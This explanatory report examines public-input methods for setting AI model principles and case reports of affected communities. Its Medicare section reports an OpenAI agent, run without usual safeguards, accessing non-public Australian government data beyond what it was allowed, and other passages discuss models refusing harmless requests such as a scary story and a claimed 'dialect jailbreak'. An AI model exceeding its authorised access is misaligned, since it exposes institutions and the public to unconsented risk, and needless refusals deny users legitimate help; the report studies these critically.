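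The 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant suggestions, using criteria they had set beforehand. They rewrote unclear statements where they could. They also dropped requests that a constitution could not satisfy, such as that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing. Dropping that request was sensible at the time, but it left out a safety question that becomes practical once a model can send emails.

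The researchers next ranked the statements by a consensus score and took the highest until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the effective threshold at 0.723. They chose 95 because Anthropic's constitution contained that many, and they feared that a list of a very different length might disrupt the training. Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction for choosing between two answers, which left 75 principles. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

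Two or three researchers merged the statements independently and settled their differences by discussion. They did this so that an idea would not gain weight just because many people had submitted it. That is reasonable if people repeated an idea because they had not seen earlier versions of it, but it also discards evidence of what mattered most to them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that all these decisions affect how far the constitution represents the public's views. They published the anonymised votes and their code, so anyone can repeat the selection with a different threshold.

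### How the consensus score works

The score is the group-aware consensus, which is meant to stop a large group from outvoting a small one. Polis first places participants on a two-dimensional map, where people who voted alike are close together, and then divides the map into clusters. In this experiment there were two clusters, Group A with 708 people and Group B with 386. For each statement *s*, the score multiplies the two groups' rates of agreement:

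GAC(*s*) = P(agree | A, *s*) × P(agree | B, *s*)

Here P(agree | A, *s*) is the estimated probability that a random member of Group A votes "agree" on the statement. With more groups, the formula multiplies the probabilities for all of them. The result is between 0 and 1, and the average in this experiment was 0.64. A "pass" lowers the score as much as a "disagree", because only agreement counts.

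The following invented statements show how the score differs from a simple majority.

| Agreement in Group A | Agreement in Group B | Agreement among everyone | Score | Result at 0.723 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 86% | 0.720 | Just fails |
| 85% | 86% | 85% | 0.731 | Passes |
| 75% | 100% | 84% | 0.750 | Passes |
| 100% | 50% | 82% | 0.500 | Fails |

All four statements would easily win an ordinary vote. The one with the most support overall fails, while another with slightly less support passes.

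Each group also has a veto. If fewer than 72.3% of Group B agree with a statement, it fails even if everyone in Group A supports it. So 107 members of Group B, about a tenth of all participants, could block a statement by voting against it or passing.

A minority inside one of the groups has no such power. Suppose 80 participants share a religion and all object to a statement, but vote like the rest of Group A on most other subjects, so the software places them in Group A. If the other 628 members agree with the statement, Group A's rate is 628 ÷ 708 = 0.887. If 90% of Group B also agree, the score is 0.887 × 0.9 = 0.798 and the statement passes comfortably. If the software had made the 80 a third group, their rate of agreement and the score would both have been zero.

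The veto therefore depends on how the software groups participants, which it does by voting patterns, not by religion, race or disability. Huang and colleagues did not break the votes down by demographic group because they were concerned about privacy and did not want to claim to speak for particular groups. These are good reasons, but without that breakdown nobody can tell whether the constitution contains a rule that most participants from some minority rejected.

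The score also falls as the number of groups rises, even if a statement is equally popular in every group. If 90% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.81 with two groups, 0.729 with three and 0.656 with four. With four groups, it would fail at the same threshold.

### Whether this is majority rule

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, objects that the process amounts to "a kind of rule by the majority", because the principles most participants chose would govern every conversation with the model, including those with people who disagreed. He cites statements on which the two groups strongly disagreed, including that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and that it should put the common good above individual preferences or rights.

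Neither statement is in the final constitution, so these examples do not show a majority imposing its view. The score required much more agreement than a majority. But Caputo is right that the adopted principles would bind those who rejected them, including a minority that the software had absorbed into a larger group. He suggests that people might instead set the values of the AI they use in their daily lives. That would not work for rules that protect other people from the user, and neither would a choice among differently aligned systems.

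Another drawback of the high bar is that leaving out a contested statement does not make the model neutral on the subject. The researchers excluded the statement about the common good and an opposing one that favoured individual liberty, but a user may still ask whether a town should force a family to sell its house to make way for a hospital. The model will answer from its other principles and whatever it learned in training, so when participants disagree about a principle, the decision falls to the model and the company that trained it.

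Statements that nearly everyone accepts also tend to be vague. The constitution tells the model to choose the response with "the most good qualities", and elsewhere the one that is "most worthwhile" or "most acceptable". Huang and colleagues found little polarisation in the votes and suggest that public participation could transcend partisan divides. They measured polarisation as 1 minus the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed. The median was 0.25, the score a statement would get if 85% agreed and 10% disagreed. But agreement about honesty or kindness in general is weak evidence that people would agree about a particular answer. Huang and colleagues also warn that people may accept a principle and differ over how to apply it.

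### What the public's constitution changed

About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Over half its principles encouraged good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's focused more on discouraging bad behaviour.

The two lists also differ on the dangers that most concern researchers who study loss of control. Anthropic's list contained about a dozen principles against seeking power, preserving itself, putting its own interests above humanity's and similar behavior by the model. The public's list asked the model not to threaten, control or rule humans, but had no principle about self-preservation. It also lacked Anthropic's rule against giving an impression of medical authority. One of the seed statements had offered participants a similar rule, but it evidently did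 not reach the threshold. Replacing Anthropic's list with the public's would therefore have removed some protections that specialists had good reasons to include. Many of the dangers they address would not occur to someone spending a few minutes on a website.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data and the number of training steps. They gave both models standard tests. Paid raters also talked to two models at once and chose the more helpful or less harmful answer. The researchers turned these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players.

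| Test | Model with the public's constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The language, mathematics and helpfulness scores are practically equal, but the harmlessness scores are less clear. The models are equivalent on helpfulness and harmlessness according to the abstract, but according to the text, the 22-point difference in harmlessness is only just statistically significant. It favours the model trained on Anthropic's constitution, whose answers raters would prefer about 53% of the time. The paper's table labels the row "Harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but the text discusses the same figures as harmlessness. The gap is small either way, but the claim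 that public input did not reduce safety is slightly stronger than the data allow.

The clearest benefit was on a test of social bias. The test gives a model too little information to answer a question and checks whether the model falls back on a stereotype. For example, the text might mention an old man and a young man, then ask which of them forgot an appointment. The model with the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine dimensions tested, and the difference was comparatively large on disability.

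This is evidence that the public's constitution was better on bias than Anthropic's. It is weaker evidence that involving the public caused the difference, because a developer could have written the same constitution alone and trained the same model. There was also only one model for each constitution, so chance variation in training may explain part of the difference.

A less expected result came from a test on political opinion, where the model with the public's constitution reflected the opinions of every group tested, from "very conservative" to "very liberal", slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this was because it declined more often to give a view on subjective questions. The participants had asked for impartiality, and a model that follows that instruction can match their opinions less closely.

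### Whether participants accepted the finished model

Huang and colleagues report no step at which participants tried the finished model or voted on the final 75 principles as a whole. Participants could comment through a contact form, and paid raters from another company compared the models' answers. The votes are therefore evidence that participants accepted many separate statements, but not that they accepted the model.

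Under one principle in the public's constitution, the model should choose the response that is "least scary". Participants may have meant that a chatbot should not frighten people, but in the published answers, when a user requested a very scary story about death, the model with this constitution refused to write one, while the model with Anthropic's constitution wrote it.

Another principle favours responses that show improvement and learning from mistakes. Asked whether it could learn new things, the model with the public's constitution claimed to learn continuously and become smarter with more data. The other model answered more accurately that its knowledge came from its initial training. The public constitution also tells the model to be as truthful as possible, but the researchers had not asked participants what it should do when principles conflict.

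Other answers would probably have pleased the participants. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, their model explained why it was real, while the other model said it had no view. In the paper's main example of their model endorsing a principle found only in the public's constitution, the principle was against giving information without high confidence in it. But that principle had begun as one of the researchers' seed statements.

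The invitation described the statements as rules "which we will use to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior", and promised participants a part in decisions at a leading AI company. The researchers used the rules to train a model for the experiment. But according to a *New York Times* report that Caputo cites, Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, still had its original constitution when the company published the results in October 2023.

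When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it added only one principle from the experiment, which tells Claude to be understanding of, and accessible to, people with disabilities. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that this reduced stereotyping. Most of the other principles were still those the company had published in May 2023. Disabled users may well have benefited, but Anthropic chose which of the public's 75 principles to adopt, so participants had influence but no power to decide. This fits the experiment's low rating on the Democracy Levels scale.

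In January 2026 Anthropic replaced that list with its current constitution. Anthropic wrote that publishing it lets people give useful feedback, but this feedback does not determine which principles go in, whereas votes largely did in the 2023 experiment.

### Discussing examples instead of voting on principles

Giving a minority its own discussion keeps it from being lost in a larger group. For STELA, the study that Marchal and Gabriel presented at the Stanford workshop, Google DeepMind researchers held separate discussions with members of four marginalised groups in the United States, using examples of a language model's output.

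Discussing examples lets people explain why an answer bothers them, which a "disagree" vote does not. People also raise problems they would not think of if asked for a general rule. But focus groups are too small to show how common a view is, and members of a minority disagree among themselves. The study produced rules and an account of people's reasons, but did not itself change a released model.

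OpenAI paid for a wider range of trials. In 2023, its Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to try ways of involving the public in decisions about AI behaviour. OpenAI said from the start that it did not intend the results to be binding. One of the teams, at the University of Washington, worked with cases rather than principles. As Caputo describes it, the method resembles the way judges reason from earlier decisions:

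1. Researchers collect real questions, such as one on an online legal forum about a strategy for a mobile game company.
2. Legal experts compare possible answers, ranging from a refusal to specific advice, and explain what would change their minds. In this case, it would matter if many of the players were children.
3. A language model writes variations of the case in which those facts differ.
4. Members of the public judge whether the variations are suitable and how good the AI's answers to them are.

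Cases make it harder to hide a disagreement behind a vague word. People who disagree about what "fair" means may still agree on how to answer a particular question. A participant shown a refusal to write a ghost story could also have objected before the rule about scary responses reached a model. But someone must decide which facts make a new case similar to an old one. Here experts did, and members of the public were asked to judge the answers only after the experts had chosen what to vary.

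Caputo, who later began working with the team, favours combining cases with principles. When he wrote his account, the team intended to train a model on its cases but had not yet done so.

### OpenAI's rankings of model answers

In its larger experiment in 2025, OpenAI also asked people about examples. When it updated its Model Spec that February, it mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said it wanted to consider much broader public input in future. In the collective alignment exercise it published in August, participants from 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

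OpenAI compared people's rankings with the Model Spec by having a language model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People's rankings matched the model's about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is less informative than it looks. A language model interpreted the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings. Its rankings might therefore match people's because of that training, even where the text of the Spec supports a different ranking or none. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and a different selection could have produced a higher or lower figure.

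OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns and tested which new wording would bring its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the participants' responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal thoughts, which the automated method missed. But a person can't read every response if there are many more participants.

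OpenAI staff decided which proposals to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Many participants also supported allowing political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI rejected this because it feared large-scale manipulation. It also put off allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research and product development.

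OpenAI may have been right about tailored political content. Participants judged each answer separately, and a single persuasive message looks harmless to someone who isn't thinking about millions of them. People who would receive such messages could reasonably want a ban, even if most participants did not. But OpenAI could have explained the danger to participants and asked them again. That would have tested whether they accepted its reason, and would have left less of the decision to the company's staff.

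OpenAI says that it "did not directly validate" its final proposals with participants, so they may not match what people meant. One of the project's main goals was greater legitimacy, but OpenAI also says that a process with so many automated parts may not provide enough of it.

The exercise changed the text of the Model Spec, and so changed what OpenAI wants its released models to do. OpenAI's announcement reported no comparison of a model's behaviour before and after the change. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes from the public to rules that rank higher in the Spec's order of priority.

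### Letting the public set aims and experts write rules

Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) argue in *Chain of Alignment* that voting on rules and ranking answers both require the public to do too much at once. Their example is Alice, who rates a chatbot's answers to someone in a health crisis. She wants the person to survive, but she has no medical training and may choose an answer that makes things worse. Her rating mixes what she wants with a prediction about how to achieve it, and she has as much authority as a doctor only on what she wants.

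Konya and colleagues also criticise principles such as the one about "the most good qualities" in Anthropic's experiment. Deciding which qualities are good is a value judgement, so a model that applies this principle makes part of the decision that the public was supposed to make.

In Konya and colleagues' method, the public sets objectives, meaning outcomes to seek or avoid and values to respect, and experts write rules to achieve them. They tested it on three kinds of mental health question, from general requests for information to emergencies. Seven mental health experts and about 600 people chosen to represent the US public took part.

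About 300 members of the public discussed what they wanted, and a language model drafted objectives from the statements with the broadest support. The experts spent two hours improving the drafts. About 300 other members of the public then voted on the improved versions. An objective needed support from more than 75% of these voters overall and more than 66% in each subgroup, including age groups, religions, ethnic groups and political parties.

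This test handles minorities differently from the group-aware consensus. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in another scores 0.72 when the rates are multiplied, and would have narrowly failed in Anthropic's experiment. It would pass this test, because the lower rate is 80%. But a religious minority can block an objective if the researchers have counted it as a section, even if its members vote like everyone else on other subjects. Researchers still decide which minorities to count, although they have to do so openly.

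Between 96% and 98% of people supported the final sets of objectives, and support was at least 92% in every group. An earlier project that inspired the method had asked the public about a whole policy on mental health questions, and 76% supported it. Konya and colleagues suspect that people agreed more this time because they no longer had to agree about what would work.

That is plausible, but the public did not vote on the experts' rules, so the 96% covers only the aims, as with the popular "off switch" for AI. People can agree that a suicidal user should survive and keep her dignity, yet disagree sharply about whether a chatbot should alert the emergency services against her wishes.

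The experts did not all agree on which rules would help meet the objectives. For each rule and objective, the researchers took the share of experts who thought the rule would help and subtracted the share who thought it would hurt, then averaged the results over all the objectives. A rule could score from −1 to 1, and the average score was 0.35. The average may be below 1 partly because a rule written for one objective often has no effect on the others.

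These scores are the weights in a formula that rates a chatbot's answer. A language model judges how well the answer follows each rule, from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it), and the rating is the weighted average of these judgments. For example, an answer that follows a rule with a weight of 0.6 and breaks one with a weight of 0.2 gets a rating of (0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × −1) ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5.

Mental health experts also rated 65 answers directly against the objectives, and the formula's ratings closely matched theirs (a correlation of 0.84). Given one answer that the experts thought served the objectives and one that they thought did not, the formula would rate the first higher about 96% of the time. The test was small and covered only one subject. It also compared the formula only with the experts' judgment, so it does not show that the public would approve of the answers.

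Konya and colleagues did not train a model or change a released one. They suggest that a company could use the ratings to train a model, block its bad answers, or check it before release. The check could interest a regulator, because it would let someone outside the company hold a model to objectives the public had approved. Konya works for Remesh, whose discussion platform the experiment used, so he has an interest in the method's success.

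### Keeping disagreement in the text

All the methods so far look for what people agree on. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues at the University of Southern Denmark argue in *Living constitutions* (2026) that a constitution should also record where people continue to disagree. They have publicly backed national models in mind and use Denmark as their example.

They would mark each provision with one of three labels:

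- **Settled** means that discussion has produced a text without serious objections. Commitments to human rights belong here from the start.
- **Contested** means that an informed disagreement about values persists and follows social position. The constitution then contains a main version and one or more minority versions, with a note of who supports each and why.
- **Underdetermined** means that the constitution deliberately leaves the matter open, for instance because the model will operate in countries with conflicting laws.

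Under this scheme, the disputed statements about the common good and individual liberty in Anthropic's experiment might have stayed in the constitution as competing versions. A model could describe both views, use the main version by default while letting particular institutions choose the other, or, in a serious case, refer the question to a human. Beltoft and colleagues leave the choice among these options to whoever trains or deploys the model, so part of the decision is still made outside the constitution.

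A recorded minority version provides a ready alternative when opinions change, as dissenting opinions in constitutional courts sometimes do. Readers can also see whether the same community keeps losing, which a list of only the winning versions would not show. Beltoft and colleagues want the same body to write both versions so that a weak draft doesn't harm the minority's case. Anyone who wants a provision marked as contested must show that the disagreement is about values and that more information would not end it. This requirement keeps the label from becoming an excuse to avoid decisions, but it puts the burden of proof on the group that objects.

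Beltoft and colleagues have tested the process only in a computer simulation, with software agents standing in for citizens. The constitution remained stable even when half the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, as long as good-faith members held 75% of the seats in the deciding body. This is reassuring for those who fear that trolls would wreck an open process. But the result depends on already having a way to fill most of the seats with good-faith members, and agreeing on who may choose them is the harder political problem.

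They accept that whoever designs the process makes decisions nobody has authorised, which is the bootstrapping problem that Steingrüber and Baum describe. They still claim that a national programme gives the constitution a democratic legitimacy that a commercial programme cannot. But an elected government's mandate extends only to its own country, and a majority there can still neglect a minority. They have yet to ask any citizens whether a constitution written this way would be acceptable, and nobody has used the proposal to train a model.

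## Case reports from affected communities

Surveys and public-input experiments include only people whom an organisation decides to ask. Many of the people affected by AI safety work are never asked, and most of the evidence about them comes from press investigations, court cases and independent tests of models. Four well-documented cases concern speakers of minority dialects, workers who label violent material, Australians whose government data an AI agent accessed, and a Māori broadcaster. The cases differ in who bore the burden, who set the terms, what the people affected asked for, and what changed afterwards.

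### Dialects that filters misread

Many Black Americans speak African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues examined collections of tweets that researchers used to train detectors of offensive language. Detectors trained on these collections were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Human raters were part of the cause. They were less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap's team told them which dialect it was probably in.

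In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found a related problem in language models that developers had "detoxified", or steered away from offensive text. These models became worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minority groups. They traced the failure to misleading patterns in the training data. For example, abusive posts often mention gay people, so a detector may learn to treat the word "gay" as a sign of abuse. A model steered by that detector then avoids the word, even when a gay man asks for advice about coming out to his parents.

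A company can easily overlook such errors. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless messages in standard English and 4% of those in African American English. If errors are independent, someone who sends 20 harmless messages has a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block in standard English and a 56% chance in African American English. But if only one in 20 harmless messages is in African American English, the overall error rate is 2.1%, close to the rate for standard English alone.

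Later tests also found dialect bias in reward models, which predict human approval during RLHF. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) reported that these models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on average for texts in African American English, and often scored such texts below equivalent ones in mainstream English. A developer who trains a chatbot with such a reward model may therefore unintentionally teach it to avoid the dialect.

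Finished models show a similar preference. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that all six models tested preferred standard English continuations even after text in African American English. For instance, after one real tweet, "I'm going to stay in my room" scored above "Imma stay in my room".

Refusals follow a more complicated pattern. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested two small models, one from Google and one from Alibaba, on 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user said he was a Black, Singaporean or White man. In others, he did not mention his identity but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

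When the user said he was Black, the models refused more often, and their answers were less similar to the original Wikipedia text. When the instruction was in African American English, refusals fell almost to zero, and the answers were closer to the Wikipedia text than answers to standard English instructions. These answers were also more negative in tone, especially on politics and religion.

Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", but their test doesn't support so strong a term. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model past its safeguards, and one of the openings was "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of", a sentence that a model protects nobody by refusing to finish. They also used a single instruction per dialect for all the openings, written with a language model's help, and a native speaker's own phrasing might have a different effect. The result for stated identity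 is more troubling, because a user may have a good reason to say that he is Black, for example when asking about a disease that is more common among Black men.

These differences have sources other than safety training, which may even reduce some of them. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compares versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with and without safeguards. On questions in African American English, the two were about equally accurate, but the version without safeguards wrote explanations that scored 11% higher on a readability scale. The study treats this as a sign that safeguards restrain a model's tendency to simplify its answers for speakers of the dialect. But if the version without safeguards writes more simply for everyone, the difference has little to do with dialect. Training data matter too. Haq and Saldías cite research in which African American English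 made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, after automatic quality and toxicity filters had removed much of it.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites two 2025 studies in which Black users found such corrections hurtful and wanted to choose when a model uses the dialect. Requiring models to always reply in the user's dialect would not give them that choice, because someone may write casually to a chatbot and still want a job application in standard English. The paper's own remedy adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs, which changed the models' preferences more than instructions or extra training did. This shows that developers could offer a dialect setting, but users can't add one to a company's chatbot themselves.

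### The workers who label what models refuse

A company building a filter for violent and sexual text usually needs people to read and label examples. In late 2021, OpenAI signed contracts for this work with Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company that employed labellers in Nairobi. Billy Perrigo described the work in *TIME* in January 2023, using internal documents and interviews with four of the workers. About three dozen people read passages describing child sexual abuse, murder, torture and suicide. OpenAI used their labels to train a detector that could keep such text out of ChatGPT's answers.

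The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama said that the $12.50 also covered premises, benefits and supervisors, and that workers could earn more than *TIME* reported. Workers described targets of 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the figure was 70. All four workers said the material had scarred them mentally. They had access to counselling but found it unhelpful, and said that pressure to meet targets left little time for it.

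OpenAI told *TIME* that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, although OpenAI had decided what it needed labelled and had agreed the price. This made it hard for workers to know which company to hold responsible. The contracts totalled about $200,000, so OpenAI could probably have afforded much better wages and counselling. The safety benefit to ChatGPT's users therefore does little to justify the workers' conditions.

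The labellers had agreed to do the work, but people who badly need a wage may accept terms that they could reasonably reject. Some people who did similar work for Facebook say they did not know what they were agreeing to. Daniel Motaung, who moved from South Africa to Nairobi to moderate posts for Sama, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2022. He alleges that the recruiters did not explain what the job involved and that Sama dismissed him for organising his colleagues.

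In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on products including ChatGPT, Facebook and TikTok voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union. In July, four former ChatGPT labellers petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate their working conditions and regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work. Their demands concerned how companies treat the people who make filtering possible, and they did not ask companies to stop filtering violent material. A larger public vote on a chatbot's principles would probably not address these demands.

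The litigation has mainly concerned Facebook. In 2023, more than 180 former moderators sued Meta and two of its contractors, including Sama, over their dismissal. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but in September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that the moderators could sue it in Kenya. In December 2024, their lawyers filed medical reports in which a Kenyan psychiatrist had diagnosed more than 140 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder. The courts had not decided by then whether Meta owed the moderators compensation.

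These diagnoses are strong evidence that moderation can do serious harm. They are weaker evidence of harm to the ChatGPT labellers, who read text, whereas Facebook's moderators also watched videos. The people examined were suing their employers, so their rate of illness may differ from that of moderators in general.

Sama ended its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early, after a dispute over a separate project to collect sexual and violent images. The labellers no longer had to read the passages, but most of them moved to other work that didn't pay the monthly bonus for explicit material, and others lost their jobs. The companies had decided when the work would start and stop, and both decisions harmed the workers.

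### An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Sama's workers at least knew that they were working on an AI system, but nobody in Australia knew about the Medicare access until September. Medicare manages health data for more than 27 million people, according to VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026).

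OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. The government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct who knew what and when.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
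|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieved public and non-public data from a Medicare statistics portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the incident during a review of past tests and training |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff noticed the email |
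| 15 September | They confirmed the weakness in the portal |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials had been told |

OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor. Much of this reassurance comes from the company's own investigation. But OpenAI had exposed a public institution to a risk that neither the institution nor the people who depend on it had agreed to. Under the all-affected principle, both would have had a claim to a say.

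OpenAI's notice came 83 days after the access and 29 days after its security team had documented the incident. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports his explanation that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He conceded that it should have shared partial information sooner. Earlier notice would have mattered because someone else could have used the same weakness while Services Australia knew nothing about it. Kwon also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

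Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear at the hearing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He had met Australia's deputy prime minister in September, a week before the government received formal notice (HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*). The government's own delays were shorter, but almost 36 hours passed before anyone at Services Australia noticed OpenAI's email, and the Prime Minister's office heard about the breach only nine days after the email was sent.

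OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches. They acknowledged that reporting was currently at their discretion, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Australians therefore had to rely on the company that caused the breach to tell them about it.

The people affected have had little redress. HeadTopics reports that the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. Several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when journalists asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

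The government and Parliament examined the incident separately. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review of how the government prepares for and responds to such incidents. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* lists four collaborators, all government bodies, and does not mention consulting patients or the public. The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November but did not release the full report. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations call for officials to consider reporting rules but do not themselves create a duty to report.

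The parliamentary committee let elected representatives of both main parties question the companies in public. On 12 October, it advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The government then announced plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents promptly or refusing independent checks. It intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

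Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary of the committee's final report, describes 46 recommendations, none of which changes the law by itself. The committee wants independent evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a company's systems. It also recommends that regulators be barred from basing penalties on companies' mandatory reports of possible unauthorised activity, although they could still investigate independently.

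That protection makes a company less likely to hide an incident, so the people affected may hear about it sooner. But it could also make the company harder to punish, especially when regulators have little evidence beyond the company's own report. In the Medicare case, this trade-off would probably favour the public, because the harm seems to have been small and the operator needed to repair the portal. If an agent had copied patients' records, those patients would have had much stronger reasons to want compensation as well as prompt notice, and a penalty paid to the state would not by itself compensate them.

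### Te Hiku Media and the Māori language

At Te Hiku Media, a community set its own conditions before anyone built a system. Te Hiku is a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, owned by five iwi, or tribes. In 2018, it wanted software to transcribe its archive of spoken te reo Māori, the Māori language, so it ran a competition in which about 2,500 people recorded themselves reading aloud. Within ten days it had more than 300 hours of speech, which it used to build its own speech recognition system.

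The broadcaster, Te Hiku, has turned down companies that wanted the data. It wrote the Kaitiakitanga Licence, named after a Māori principle of guardianship. Under this principle, Te Hiku looks after the recordings for the people they came from rather than treating them as property to sell. Anyone who uses the data must respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers consented to, and return benefits to Māori. Speakers knew these aims when they made the recordings, whereas Australians learned of OpenAI's agent three months after it had reached their government's data.

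Te Hiku controls the models it builds as well as its data. It decides what to train, who may use the result, and for what purposes, and it can refuse to license its data for a project such as a surveillance tool. But speech recognition software involves fewer contested decisions than a general chatbot. Its developers have to make it handle accents and spelling well, but they don't have to decide whether it should answer a question about suicide or how it should describe a land dispute. Te Hiku's success is therefore good evidence that a community can govern a specialised system, but weaker evidence that it could write the safety rules for a general one.

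The licence also does not cover models trained on other data. In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on audio from the internet. The audio included 1,381 hours of te reo Māori, more than four times as much as Te Hiku had collected in its competition. Members of Te Hiku's team objected publicly that they did not know where the audio had come from or whether the speakers had agreed to its use. OpenAI did not need to accept Te Hiku's conditions because it had found recordings elsewhere. A community's refusal to share data has more effect when the community holds most of the data a company needs.

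Te Hiku's authority has limits within Māori society too. The five iwi that own it do not represent all Māori, and some speakers may want companies to use their recordings freely so that popular products work well in te reo. Still, the iwi have a much better claim than a foreign company to decide for their own members, who can also take their objections to people they know.

### Whether inclusion can end dependence

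Valenzuela and Harding report that Marie-Therese Png of Oxford told the 2023 Stanford workshop that a handful of companies and governments hold most of the power over AI. She said this lets developers use cheap labour from the Global South and keep a disproportionate share of the returns. People in those countries often have no part in assessing the systems. Png wanted all relevant stakeholders to help design and govern AI, partly because those with power influence what counts as a risk. But she warned that structural harms could persist even with greater inclusion, and would then undermine shared governance.

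This could have happened to the Nairobi labellers. If OpenAI had invited them to help write ChatGPT's rules on violent content, they would have had useful advice, because they had read more of that content than almost anyone. But Sama could still have ended the project at short notice, so a worker who depended on its wages would have had reason to avoid criticising OpenAI. The invitation would have helped them much more if it had come with secure employment or a union that could negotiate their pay.

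Te Hiku depends on others in a different way. It controls its recordings, but has trained speech models with chips and software from the American company Nvidia. Png drew attention to the international supply chains behind AI hardware, which few communities can influence. Most organisations buy equipment from someone else, and Te Hiku's control still matters because Nvidia's chips do not determine who may use the recordings. The dependence would become a serious problem if a supplier or a foreign government restricted access to the technology and no alternative existed.

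Png's warning applies most strongly when the people taking part can't realistically walk away. Participation may still be useful while economic inequality persists. The labellers' petition, for instance, was a form of participation aimed at the terms of their employment. Png acknowledged that it is unclear whom to consult in countries that have little power over AI. A related worry at the workshop was that long discussions could delay justice. Organisers could reduce that danger by paying overdue wages or repairing a known fault before consulting people about wider principles.

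### How these cases came to light

Case reports can establish a mechanism, such as a detector learning to treat dialect as abuse, and can show that consent was missing. Services Australia, for example, could not have agreed to the access because it did not know about it. But four cases cannot show how often such things happen, and these four are well known partly because someone had the means to document them.

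Researchers have collected many tweets in African American English, but speakers of a dialect with little writing online may face the same errors without anyone measuring them. Some of Sama's workers were willing to talk to a journalist, while labellers elsewhere may fear losing their jobs if they do. Te Hiku had its own broadcasting service and technical staff, but a community with neither could object to a model and receive no attention.

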